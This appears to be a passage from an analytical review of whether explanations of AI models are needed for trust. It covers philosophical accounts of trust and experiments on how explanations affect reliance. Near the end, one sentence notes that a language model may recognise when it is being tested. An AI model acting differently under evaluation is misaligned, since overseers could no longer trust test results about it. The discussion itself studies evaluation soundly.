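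One weakness of intrinsic trust is that it depends on the user's prior beliefs, so it is good evidence about a model only if those beliefs are sound. Surgeons once recommended radical mastectomy because of a mistaken theory, and a model that relied on the same theory would have matched their idea of good reasoning exactly. But they might have distrusted a model that had found a real but unfamiliar sign of disease.

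Jacovi and colleagues also argue that interpretability can matter even when the contract concerns only accuracy. They imagine a model that is no better than chance overall but fails in a regular way. Suppose it predicts whether people will repay loans, and is right about 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of the self-employed. If there are equal numbers of each, its accuracy is

½ × 90% + ½ × 10% = 50%

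A bank that knew only the model's overall accuracy would throw the model away. But if an explanation revealed that the model was usually right about salaried applicants and usually wrong about self-employed ones, the bank could accept the predictions for the first group, reverse them for the second, and be right 90% of the time. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell its correct outputs from its mistakes, and that this trust doesn't depend on the model's general performance.

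They are right that one average can hide useful information. But the bank could have found the same pattern by calculating accuracy separately for the two groups, which requires only the model's outputs and the correct answers. Jacovi and colleagues accept that well-calibrated probabilities can have a similar effect. So the example is a stronger argument for reporting more than one number than for interpretability, unless nobody would think to look for the pattern.

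### Trust as relying without checking

*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) uses a more practical account called "trust as anti-monitoring". A hospital trusts its X-ray model in this sense when it relies on the model without continually checking it. The hospital can easily observe this trust by counting how many X-rays its radiologists re-read.

It is also fairly easy to say when stopping the checks makes sense. Let *q* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *r* the share of those errors that a second reading would catch, *L* the average cost of an error that nobody catches, and *c* the cost of a second reading. Re-reading an X-ray is worth the money as long as

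*q* × *r* × *L* > *c*

In an invented example, a hospital can get a second reading of a case for £10. The second reading catches 80% of the model's errors, and each uncaught error costs £2,000. Checking is worthwhile if the model is wrong in more than 1 in 160 cases. If the model gets 480 randomly chosen cases right in a row, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the error rate is lower than that, and can reasonably stop checking. The hospital can run this test without understanding the model.

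Once a hospital stops checking a model, it won't notice if the error rate rises. The error rate of the cancer model that Véliz and colleagues imagined could rise once the toxic factory closed. If the hospital knew that the model relied on patients' addresses, it would know to start checking again then. Otherwise, it could re-read a small random sample of cases for as long as it used the model, which would take more work but might also reveal changes that nobody had predicted.

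Ferrario and Loi hold that explainability fosters trust in AI only when it helps people form a justified belief that a system is trustworthy, and this belief contributes to their relying on it without monitoring. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* objects that explanations may lead people to rely on a system even when they shouldn't, and cites earlier work in which explanations made people more likely to trust automated systems whether or not those systems were correct. Ferrario and Loi can say that this isn't the kind of trust they meant, but a hospital can't ensure that explanations produce only justified trust. Before it reduces its checks, it should find out whether explanations help its doctors judge when to rely on the system or just make them monitor it less.

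### Trust as a moral relation

Philosophers often mean something more personal by trust. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Annette Baier (1986) started from the fact that we can't always guard the things we care about. Her examples include a stamp collection and a rubber tree too large to travel with. We have to leave such things in the care of other people, preferably people we trust.

Baier distinguished trust from reliance by the appropriate response when something goes wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought that disappointment is appropriate if we merely relied on someone, but that someone we trusted can also betray us or let us down. The entry adds that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but don't trust them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the philosopher Katherine Hawley's example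 of a shelf that gives way under a vase. The vase's owner may well be upset, but it would be inappropriate for her to feel betrayed by the shelf.

An X-ray model, like the shelf, seems to be something we can rely on but not trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one account on which people can trust only things that have wills, because only those can have goodwill. This includes firms and governments, and would include an artificial agent, but it excludes machinery. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by considering what trust is for. Trust helps people cope with being vulnerable to one another, and this works only if the trusted party can respond to being trusted. Animals and institutions may be able to do so, but narrow AI systems can't. The article concludes that we should trust people who can respond to our trust and whom we can hold responsible.

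Jacovi and colleagues resist the word "reliance" for a different reason, which is that people attribute intentions to AI and may therefore feel betrayed when it fails. That may be true, but Baier's distinction concerns which response is appropriate, not which response people have. Jacovi and colleagues agree that an AI has no real intentions. Shen, who thinks of AI as a tool, adopts Baier's notion of reliance. From a common list of what people look for in one another (ability, benevolence, integrity and predictability), he keeps only ability and predictability.

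*Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) points out that if only agents can be objects of trust, it becomes harder to express distrust of anything else. Yet a doctor who says she distrusts an X-ray model seems to be making a sensible claim. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) describe a related problem in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. If trust is only a matter of evidence, it is hard to say how a trustworthy system differs from a reliable one, but if trust requires goodwill, talk of trustworthy AI is a mistake. They still defend the notion of trustworthy AI, as something that overlaps with trust between people but is distinct from it.

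### Baron's argument

The philosopher Sam Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, turned these distinctions into an argument against the trust motive:

1. Some kinds of trust plausibly do require explainability.
2. Those kinds of trust are not appropriate for AI.
3. The kinds of trust that are appropriate for AI do not require explainability.
4. So explainability is not necessary for any trust in AI that matters.

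Baron discussed several kinds of trust in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an interview with the Australian radio programme Philosopher's Zone. He started with trust between people. If he asks a friend to look after his cat, he may trust her to do it out of goodwill or a feeling of obligation. For this trust to be reasonable, he has to understand why she acts as she does, and the same would be true of an AI. But he thinks it is implausible that the AI systems now in general use have minds sophisticated enough for goodwill or moral commitment, so it would be a mistake to trust them in this way.

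The third step concerns weaker attitudes. One is plain reliance, such as relying on a ladder not to collapse. Another is an unquestioning attitude, which means relying on something without constantly asking whether we should. People often adopt this attitude because they would get little done if they kept questioning their tools. A third is giving a system discretionary authority, much as a client gives a lawyer power of attorney, and expecting it to work as it should. If it doesn't, we may be able to blame the people who built it, but not the system itself.

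Baron thinks a good record can justify all three. He imagines someone who finds an alien device in a field and discovers over time that it is very good at recommending recipes. It seems perfectly reasonable for the finder to rely on the device, even if explaining how it works is impossible in principle.

The example makes the third step look easier than it is. People who follow the device's recipes can judge them as soon as they eat, but a doctor who follows an X-ray model may not learn that it was wrong until months later, if ever. The pneumonia model would have had an excellent record as long as nobody acted on its predictions. Baron asks for accuracy across varied circumstances, including different countries, which would solve part of the problem. But where the relevant evidence would be too slow or too dangerous to collect, people may have no record that justifies reliance.

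Ning Fan holds that opaque AI systems are not appropriate objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, replies that Baron's case for trusting such systems is stronger than Fan allows. According to Robertson, Baron claims that we can trust unexplainable systems "given a sound inductive basis". With that qualification the claim is plausible, but a particular hospital would still have to determine whether its basis is sound enough, and knowing how the model works may help it do so.

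Baron also argues only that explainability is not necessary for trust. He accepts that being able to explain a system, or knowing that someone else can, makes it easier to rely on. A researcher can therefore accept his whole argument and still say that interpretability is one good way to earn trust.

### Trust in the people behind the model

The interviewer suggested to Baron that AI is part of a network of people who design, sell and use it, and that trusting these people may require the more personal kind of trust. Baron agreed, but said that we would then be trusting the people rather than the AI, as with any other technology. Shen makes the same distinction when he separates trust in an AI from trust in an AI that somebody else is using, perhaps with conflicting interests.

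The difference between trust and expected performance matters most to people who cannot choose whether others use a model on them. Suppose a lender's model predicts very accurately which borrowers will accept a high interest rate without complaining. The lender may have good reason to trust the model's predictions, but the borrowers have good reason not to trust the lender. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) argues that a system's design should not convince people to trust it when the social context suggests that others are using it against their interests. It calls people's justified caution in such cases "healthy distrust".

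Understanding the model wouldn't solve the borrowers' problem. It might usefully help them prove what the lender was doing, but it would give them less reason to trust the lender. To earn their trust, the lender could start by changing what the model was for. The borrowers would then need assurance that it had kept its word, such as checks by an outside auditor or a penalty for breaking it. The auditor might inspect the model, but might learn as much by comparing the rates that similar borrowers paid.

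### Reasons owed to the people affected

People may also have a claim to an explanation whether or not it affects their trust. In the United States, lenders who refuse credit must give the applicant their main specific reasons, at least if she asks, and saying that her score was too low isn't enough. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps* gives European data protection law as its second reason for explanations. According to the paper, AI systems must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" under this law, and should ideally explain the decision too.

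The usefulness of reasons is easiest to see when there has been a mistake. Imagine a lender with a very simple model:

score = 700 − 35 × (number of late payments)

Suppose a lender's model scores loan applicants, who need at least 600. One woman's file shows four late payments, so she scores 560 and the lender turns her down. Knowing only that the model is 95% accurate doesn't help her much. But if the lender tells her that late payments were the reason, she can check the file and discover that two of them belong to someone with the same name. Her correct score is 630, so she should get the loan.

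However accurate the model was, this applicant would still need a way to challenge a wrong decision about her. A right to human review would help even without an explanation, but she would have to guess which facts to present.

Lipton discussed such explanations separately from trust, as part of fair and ethical decision-making. He argued that they seem useful only if they give clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims, and if people can dispute those claims and get the decision changed. He also asked how anyone could prove an explanation correct and "not merely appeasing". Suppose the model had rejected the woman because of her address, but a separate explanation program gave late payments as the reason. She would correct her file and be refused again. The reasons an explanation gives must therefore be ones that actually produced the decision, though it can leave out most of the model's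 workings.

Giving reasons can make a model less accurate. Lipton notes that people can improve some of the inputs to a credit score without becoming more likely to repay. For example, they can lower their debt ratio by periodically asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same amount. If enough applicants learn to do this, the score will predict repayment less well. A lender can limit this problem by choosing inputs that are hard to improve without managing debt better, such as whether people pay on time. The lender may still have to give up some accuracy, but a person's right to challenge a decision may be worth the lost accuracy.

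None of this depends on trust. An applicant can use the reasons whether she thinks all banks are crooked or trusts hers completely, because her file may contain a mistake in either case. The worry that Véliz and colleagues raised about value judgements hidden in treatment recommendations likewise concerns patients' informed consent, not their trust. They also suggest that if doctors could retrace a recommendation, it would be easier to hold them accountable for following it. Such explanations may well increase trust in banks or hospitals, but that would be a side effect. Defending them on grounds of trust weakens the case for them, because it invites the reply that an accuracy score would be enough.

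Baron comes close to a similar point at the end of his interview, when he allows that society might be morally better off if people insisted on systems they understood, even if that meant some loss of efficiency. He describes this as partly a political question. His argument about trust doesn't count against this possible reason for wanting interpretability.

### Whether vagueness defeats the trust motive

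*The epistemologies of trust* (2026) notes that governments have adopted "Trustworthy AI" as a goal without widespread agreement on what it means, and attributes the disagreement to differences in worldview rather than a technical gap. Tech Policy Press' *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies* identifies eight conceptions of trust and considers only one appropriate for relations between people and AI. It warns that developers may use the word to refer to evidence about a system while users take it to mean something moral and personal. For example, a vendor could call its X-ray model trustworthy because it passed a test, and patients could think this meant somebody was looking after their interests.

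Still, vagueness doesn't defeat the trust motive, because each of the senses above is clear enough for us to say what would satisfy it. Jacovi and colleagues even provide a way to measure one of them. But because the term is vague, researchers who say that their method increases trust need to explain whose trust they mean and what that person is trusting the model to do. If they mean ease, they should admit that a misleading explanation might work equally well. If they mean warranted trust, they should show that it falls when the model gets worse.

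Once they have done this, the common claim that people *cannot* trust a model without understanding it is hard to defend. Only the moral sense of trust plausibly requires an explanation, and it doesn't suit current models. The claim that interpretability can help people trust a model for good reasons can still be defended, though how much it helps depends on the other evidence they have.

| Sense | Meaning | What would supply it | Is interpretability needed? |
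|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | A person feels comfortable using the model | Familiarity, a recommendation, or an explanation, whether or not it is true | No |
| Warranted trust | A person accepts a risk because she believes the model will keep a stated contract, and the model's ability to do so causes her belief | Relevant tests, or reasoning that she understands and has sound grounds to approve | No, but it may help where tests are inadequate |
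| Relying without checking | A person uses the model without monitoring it | Evidence that errors are rare enough, and some way to notice if this changes | No, but it may show which changes to watch for |
| Unquestioning attitude or discretionary authority | A person stops asking whether to use the model, or lets it decide for her | A good record in varied conditions, and makers who answer for failures | No, if the record is good enough |
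| Moral trust | A person expects goodwill or commitment | An understanding of why the trusted party acts as it does | Plausibly yes, but this sense suits people and institutions, not current models |
| Reasons owed (not a sense of trust) | A person can find out why a decision went against her and challenge it | Faithful reasons, and a way to get the decision changed | Yes, for the reasons behind that decision |

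## Experiments on whether explanations help people trust the right predictions

A doctor who sees an explanation still has to decide whether this patient is one of the few for whom the model is wrong. Defenders of interpretability often hope that explanations will help her accept the model's correct outputs and question the wrong ones. Researchers can test this by giving explanations to some people and not others, but they must also record what people do with the model's advice, and many record only how much people say they trust it.

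### Ratings and reliance

Researchers measure trust with questionnaires that ask people who have used a model how much they agree with statements such as "I am confident in the tool", usually on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. They measure reliance from behaviour, using tasks with known answers and counting how often people follow the model when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong (overreliance).

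Suppose a radiologist decides whether each of 100 X-rays shows pneumonia, with advice from a model that is correct on 80 of them. There are only two possible answers, so she gets the case right whenever she rejects wrong advice. The table shows some ways she might use the advice.

| How she uses the advice | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Cases she gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
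| Always follows it | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Follows 70%, with no pattern | 56 | 14 | 62 |
| Follows 80%, with no pattern | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| Follows 90%, with no pattern | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Follows 80%, mostly when it is right | 72 | 8 | 84 |

In general, if the model is right in a share *p* of cases, and she follows a share *r* of its right advice and a share *w* of its wrong advice, then

her accuracy = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*)

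She beats the model only if she rejects more wrong answers than right ones. In the last row she rejects 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones, so she gets four more cases right than the model does.

If explanations persuaded her to follow 90% of the advice instead of 70%, she would get 12 more cases right. This would count as a benefit in an experiment, although she would have learned nothing about which advice to follow and would still do worse than the model alone. Her overall rate of following advice doesn't show whether she follows the right advice either. Two of the radiologists in the table follow 80% of it, but one gets 16 more cases right than the other.

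A questionnaire reveals even less, because all five might rate their trust at 4 out of 5. People's ratings can also differ from what they do. A radiologist may trust a model but still check it because a missed pneumonia could be fatal, or doubt it but follow it because she is tired. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues note in *Show me the evidence* (2026) that people may also follow bad advice by mistake or to avoid responsibility for a decision. In their fact-checking experiment, they report a correlation of 0.43 between participants' trust ratings and how often participants followed the AI, which would mean that ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The overall correlation is doubtful, because they also report a negative correlation within each of the three groups they compared, and the groups were too similar for both results to be plausible.

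### Trust drawn from performance figures

Lipton's objection assumes that accuracy figures can supply trust, which in practice depends on whether people know how to interpret them. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 196 people imagined running a company and rated models that recognise handwritten digits. One model was 99% accurate on one set of digits and 80% on another, while a second model was 95% and 90% accurate. The researchers considered the second model more trustworthy because the large gap between the first model's scores suggests that it had memorised digits instead of learning to recognise them. People who looked only for the highest score would choose the first model instead.

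One hundred of the participants also compared two models with identical accuracy figures, using a picture of which digits each model was uncertain about. One model was uncertain about badly written digits, and the other about clearly written ones. The accuracy figures gave no reason to prefer either model, but people who understood the picture would prefer the one that was uncertain about badly written digits. This design is better than asking whether explanations increase trust, because it compares trust in a better and a worse model. However, it relies on ratings, so it cannot show whether people would use the better model more sensibly.

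People also judge a model's accuracy from their own use of it, which can mislead them. If the hospital's X-ray model is 92% accurate, a doctor who checks ten of its outputs has a 57% chance of seeing at least one mistake (1 − 0.92^10). If she reacts strongly to small mistakes, as people with algorithm aversion do, she may give up on a good model. But a model that is only 80% accurate would make at most one mistake in ten cases about 38% of the time. The hospital's figure from 2,000 test cases is much better evidence about similar patients, even if her own ten cases are more vivid.

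### Explanations and trust ratings

Explanations often raise people's trust ratings. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) built an online game in which people reviewed loan applications with advice from two models. One was about 90% accurate. The other was about 65% accurate because Sunny had randomised 40% of the answers it was trained on. Each participant got no explanation, a list of the most important inputs, a more detailed account, or an interactive explanation that let them ask questions. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.51 with the list, 3.87 with the detailed account and 4.22 with the interactive version.

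The gap between no explanation and the interactive version is about 1.8 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect. But only 15 people took part, so there were about four in each group. Replacing one person who answers 2 with one who answers 5 would raise the average of a group of four by 0.75 points, more than half the gap. The paper also gives the number of loan applications as 5 in one place and 15 in another.

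Comparing trust in the two models could have made the study more informative. If explanations produced warranted trust, they should have raised ratings of the good model and lowered ratings of the bad one. Sunny reports that experts' trust was in line with the models' quality, but doesn't give separate averages for the two models. It also reports that participants were more accepting of the bad model if they could interpret or challenge its reasoning. If this held in a larger study, it would be a reason not to use explanations to decide whether a model is good enough.

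Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) ran a larger experiment with 128 people in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*. They used charts from post-hoc explanation tools, including SHAP and LIME, in seven settings such as credit risk, heart attacks and defects in circuit boards. Each person saw the charts both alone and with an explanatory text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Participants rated how much they agreed with a statement that they trusted the prediction, and the average rating was 3.76 out of 5 for the charts alone and 4.01 with the text. This modest rise equals 0.39 standard deviations of the changes in individual participants' ratings. An earlier run with 63 people and texts by an older model, GPT-4o, found a similar rise of 0.30 points.

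People also rated their own understanding higher with the text (3.96 compared with 3.61). In the researchers' statistical analysis, these higher ratings accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust. But the researchers did not test whether people understood the models better. Someone who reads a fluent paragraph about a confusing chart may feel that the chart makes sense without being able to predict what the model will do.

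Participants saw the charts either way, so the experiment measured the effect of adding prose to an explanation, not the effect of explaining a black box. Truss and colleagues had also told the language model to include relevant accuracy improvements in the prose, and the text about circuit boards reported that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. The circuit-board setting had one of the two largest increases in trust, and some of that increase may have come from the performance figure, as we would expect from Lipton's argument.

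The experiment is decent evidence that readable text makes people say they trust a model more. But the researchers did not vary how good the models were, so the text might have had the same effect with a poor model.

### The earlier record on reliance

Studies of people's performance have had mixed results. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites Bansal and colleagues for the view that explanations help only when the AI does better than people working alone. People can then improve just by following the AI more often, as the radiologist would if she went from 70% to 90%. The paper also cites work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues as a sign that explanations can make errors harder to notice, because people defer to the machine. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people often accepted wrong suggestions unless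 the interface pushed them to think for themselves. An interface can do this by making people answer before they see the AI's suggestion.

Truss and colleagues cite a more favourable meta-analysis, which found that explanations improved people's performance on average, though the effect seems to depend on the type of explanation, the task and the user's expertise. They also describe research in which incorrect explanations did harm even when the AI's advice was correct, because people learned faulty reasoning from the explanations and kept using it after they stopped working with the AI.

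The most encouraging result comes from Senoner and colleagues' study of factory inspectors, which is the source of the figures in the circuit-board text. Hatherley and colleagues used the same team's work with radiologists in their defence of post-hoc explanations. With heatmaps, inspectors caught 93% of the faulty boards instead of 82%. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty boards caught and the share of sound boards passed, rose from 88.6% to 96.3%. The share of sound boards passed must therefore also have risen, from about 95% to more than 99%, so the inspectors did not just become more willing to call boards faulty. According to the text, heatmaps did not slow them down either.

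Explanations may be unusually useful for inspecting circuit boards, because a heatmap shows the inspector where to look and she can then see for herself whether a component is missing. They may be less useful when the person cannot quickly check what the explanation highlights.

### Professional sleep scorers

Kraft and colleagues studied a task with no such quick check: marking arousals in overnight sleep recordings. Arousals are brief disturbances of sleep that show up in recordings of brain activity, and clinics count them to help diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. Eight professional scorers marked the arousals while a neural network suggested where each one began. In black-box sessions the scorers saw only the suggestions, while in transparent sessions they also saw which signals had contributed to a suggestion and how confident the network was.

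On a scale of 1 to 10, the scorers rated their trust in the black-box AI at 7.3 and in the transparent AI at 8.8. They rated their confidence in their own unaided scoring at 8.4, slightly below their trust in the transparent AI.

Whether it deserved this trust is hard to establish, because experts disagree so much about arousals. When the researchers measured agreement between the scorers with Cohen's kappa, they got only about 0.1, where 0 is what chance would produce. They therefore used two sets of correct answers. One came from routine scoring at a clinic, which had also supplied the network's training data. The other was a consensus, which they built from the participants' unaided scores and the clinic's. They measured performance with a metric called F1:

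F1 = 2 × (arousals found) / (2 × (arousals found) + (false alarms) + (arousals missed))

Measured against the clinic's answers, the eight scorers' average F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.56 with the network's help (a perfect score is 1), while the network alone scored 0.70. Measured against the consensus, their average was 0.57 with or without help. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.03 to 0.04, so a large average benefit for these scorers is unlikely. With help, they each found about 13 more arousals on average, but also marked about 34 more false ones.

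The scorers had moved towards the habits of the clinic that trained the network, but they had not become more accurate by the standard of their profession as a whole. Kraft and colleagues conclude that, on average, the scorers could not reliably tell the network's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones. This comparison combines black-box and transparent sessions, so it doesn't show whether transparency made a difference.

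To study transparency, the researchers again measured F1 against the clinic's answers and divided the scorers' F1 by the network's F1 on the same recording. In some sessions the scorers had the network's help from the start, and in others they used it to review their finished work.

| Session | Scorers with help | Network alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, black box | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
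| Review, transparent | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| From the start, black box | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| From the start, transparent | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |

Their main finding is that transparent help in a review was about 30% better than black-box help, since 0.90 is about 1.3 times 0.69. But the scorers' own F1 was only 0.07 higher with transparent help. Much of the difference in the ratio is because the network did worse on the recording in the transparent session. When the scorers had help from the start, their F1 was lower with transparency. Each type of session used a different patient's recording, so any of these differences might be due to the patients.

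The ratio is also a poor measure of judgement. The network alone outscored the scorers in every type of session, so a scorer who copied it would have had a ratio of 1. A higher ratio could mean that explanations helped people choose between suggestions, or only that people accepted more of them. The scorers did add more arousals in transparent reviews than in black-box ones.

One scorer said that the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly. After reviewing the AI's suggestions, this scorer had found 75 of the 76 arousals in the consensus, but their false marks had risen from 156 to 236. In one black-box session, the same scorer looked only where the AI had marked arousals, accepted nearly every suggestion and finished in five minutes.

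The transparent sessions took about twice as long as the black-box ones, though one scorer felt that they went much faster. Whether or not the explanations helped scorers judge individual arousals, they may have been useful to the network's developers. They showed that breathing and pulse signals influenced the network most, whereas scoring guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain signals. This finding could lead to a better model, and one participant suggested giving priority to changes in the brain signals.

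### Fact-checkers with evidence

Warren and colleagues separated right advice from wrong advice much more clearly in their fact-checking experiment. They showed 208 people recruited online eight claims each, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty score, and the participants chose between using the model's verdict and doing more research. The researchers had picked the claims so that the model was right about four and wrong about four.

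One group got an explanation of the verdict, and another got an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, for example because two documents conflicted. The control group saw only the verdict and certainty score. Everyone could click to read the two documents the model had based its verdict on. The last column of the table averages the share of right verdicts that people used and the share of wrong verdicts that they declined.

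| Group | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Appropriate choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 68.3% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 69.6% |

The participants clearly had some ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, but explanations had no detectable effect on this ability or on trust ratings. The researchers recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, but they could have missed a small one.

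Explanations did change how people worked. In the control group, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had explanations. So explanations seem to have saved some reading without making decisions noticeably worse. This is a benefit in speed or convenience, and it may depend on being able to consult the documents when needed. Some participants used the explanations and documents together. One wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic".

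The same skill at spotting errors may be worth a lot or nothing, depending on how good the model is. Across all groups, people used 73.4% of right verdicts and 35.7% of wrong ones. If we treat declining a verdict as reversing it, people with these rates would get 69% of the claims right with a model that was right half the time. With a model that was right 80% of the time, they would get

0.8 × 73.4% + 0.2 × 64.3% ≈ 72%

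and would do better to follow it always. The break-even point is a model that is right about 71% of the time. This is only a rough guide, since people who declined a verdict would have gone on to do more research, and they would probably follow a better model more often.

### Trust in wrong answers

A persuasive but misleading explanation can lead a person who relies on it to trust a wrong answer. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) compared people's trust in right answers with ordinary explanations to their trust in wrong answers with misleading ones. More than 200 people rated their trust on a seven-point scale and said what it was based on. In about 65% of cases, they named the explanation.

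| What people said they relied on | Right answer, ordinary explanation | Wrong answer, misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Their own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

When people relied on the explanation, there was no statistically significant difference between their trust in right and wrong answers. When they relied on their own knowledge, they trusted wrong answers much less than right ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that most people base their trust on explanations and so can't tell when the answers are wrong.

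This is probably too strong. People who noticed that an answer was wrong would tend to say they had relied on their own knowledge, which would leave the less observant ones in the first row. Overall, people at every level of education trusted the wrong answers somewhat less. Still, many people found an explanation convincing and trusted a wrong answer about as much as others trusted a right one.

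The difficulty of the question also affected trust. On easy questions, average trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones, but on hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in medicine and the life sciences, where the averages were 5.10 for wrong answers and 4.76 for right ones. This fits the contrast between circuit boards and sleep recordings, since people seem to resist a bad explanation when they can check it. Unfortunately, doctors may want help most with the cases they find hardest to check.

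### Confidence scores as an alternative

A hospital could instead give its doctors a confidence score for each X-ray. The score is calibrated if predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. Engineers can check this on held-out cases without understanding the model, so calibrated confidence is a natural alternative to explanations for anyone who agrees with Lipton.

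Suppose again that a model is right about 80 of 100 X-rays, and that it is 96% confident about half of them and 64% confident about the rest. If it is calibrated, it gets 48 of the first 50 right and 32 of the other 50. A doctor could accept the confident outputs and read the other X-rays herself. If she is right about 76% of those, she gets 38 right and the total is 86. If she is right about only 60%, the total is 78, which is worse than the model alone.

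She can therefore use the score to find doubtful cases, but not to correct them. In a yes-or-no task, calibrated confidence in the model's chosen answer is never below 50%, so the score alone never gives her a reason to reverse the output. To do better than the model, she needs other information about the doubtful cases. This may partly explain why the rules Shi and colleagues tried, which mostly used confidence to choose between human and AI answers, produced no gain on average.

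An explanation might supply that other information. If it shows that the model reacted to a patch on the lung that the doctor knows is an old scar, she has a reason to overrule the model. But most explanation methods produce a justification whether the output is right or wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, the explanations always supported the verdict. Explanations help a doctor judge whether an output is right only if wrong outputs tend to come with visibly worse reasons, and the misleading explanations show that they may not.

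Confidence scores can also be misleading when a model is used at a new hospital. Model A, which recognises pneumonia by a letter in the corner of the X-ray, could have perfectly calibrated scores at the first hospital and scores just as high at the second, where it is right only half the time. A hospital could reasonably use explanations to look for such faults before adopting a model, then use confidence scores to guide its doctors.

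The experiments do not settle whether explanations or certainty scores are the better guide to single cases. Warren and colleagues found that people paid attention to the score, using 63% of verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. But the researchers had deliberately made right and wrong verdicts equally common at both levels, so the score could not help people find errors. The score also wasn't a calibrated probability, since the model judged a claim about windmills "false" with 31% certainty when the only other possible verdict was "true". How much a score helps people who follow it this readily may depend on its quality, and a poor one could badly mislead them. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which information about uncertainty reduced overreliance.

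In the sleep study, transparent help included both explanations and confidence traces, so we can't separate their effects. The scorers rated the confidence trace 8.5 out of 10 for helpfulness and the explanations of single arousals 8.4. These ratings are opinions, and the scorers' performance against the consensus standard gives some reason to doubt them.

### Experts, laypeople and rare errors

According to the surveys that Kraft and colleagues cite, only about a fifth of evaluations of explanation methods include a study with people, and about 5% test explanations with real users doing real tasks. Experts are hard to recruit. Many sleep scorers declined to take part, mainly because they feared that AI would take their jobs or that the study would make their expertise public. The eight who agreed may well have been friendlier to AI than their colleagues.

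Lay participants are easier to find than experts, but they may respond differently to explanations. Kraft and colleagues describe a study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. An explanation that helps a beginner may only repeat what an expert already knows. But an expert may notice a mistake in an explanation that a layperson would accept, so studies of online volunteers could overestimate or underestimate how much explanations would help in a hospital.

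People in these experiments also have little to lose. Jacovi and colleagues held that trust requires vulnerability, and someone who approves an imaginary loan risks no money. Real doctors might check more carefully because a patient's health depends on it, or less carefully because they have 60 more X-rays to read that day. Most of the experiments also lasted a single session, so they can't show how people would behave after a year with the same model. Fan and colleagues found that trust fell gradually as people repeatedly noticed misleading explanations, and recovered after a run of ordinary ones, but they observed this within one study.

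A more technical problem is that good models make few errors. Suppose a hospital hopes that explanations will reduce the share of wrong outputs its doctors follow from 40% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 350 wrong outputs in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 353

With a model that is 92% accurate, that means about 4,400 X-rays with explanations and another 4,400 without. If the model is wrong half the time, as in the fact-checking experiment, about 700 in each group would be enough. Researchers can therefore save a lot of work by including far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. But a doctor who sees one error in every 12 or 13 cases may be less alert than someone who sees one in every two, so explanations that help people who are watching for errors may not help that doctor much.

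## Whether test scores still justify trust in frontier language models

Lipton's second premise was that tests can show an accurate enough model will perform well. He was writing about supervised classifiers like the hospital's X-ray model, whose answers engineers can check against radiologists' labels. Frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are harder to test this way. They write text and code, and some can work for hours on one task by running programs and reading the results.

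Suppose the hospital wants a language model to summarise patients' records. Two good doctors would summarise the same record differently, so there is no single correct summary to compare the model's with. The hospital could ask doctors to grade the summaries, but they would have to read the whole record to notice that a summary had left out an allergy. Longer work is even harder to grade. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), one tester used this language model to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day. Few people would read all of that afterwards. Engineers would usually run automatic checks on the finished program instead, and the reliability of the score would depend on how good those checks were.

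Staff will also give the model tasks that nobody considered when choosing it, such as writing to an insurer or fixing a spreadsheet. Shen's proof that people can evaluate trust just by running a model assumes a contract with defined tasks, but no list of tasks for a general-purpose model could be complete.

A language model may also recognise a test from the instructions and documents it is given. An X-ray, by contrast, looks the same whether it comes from a test set or the emergency department.

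### Faulty test questions

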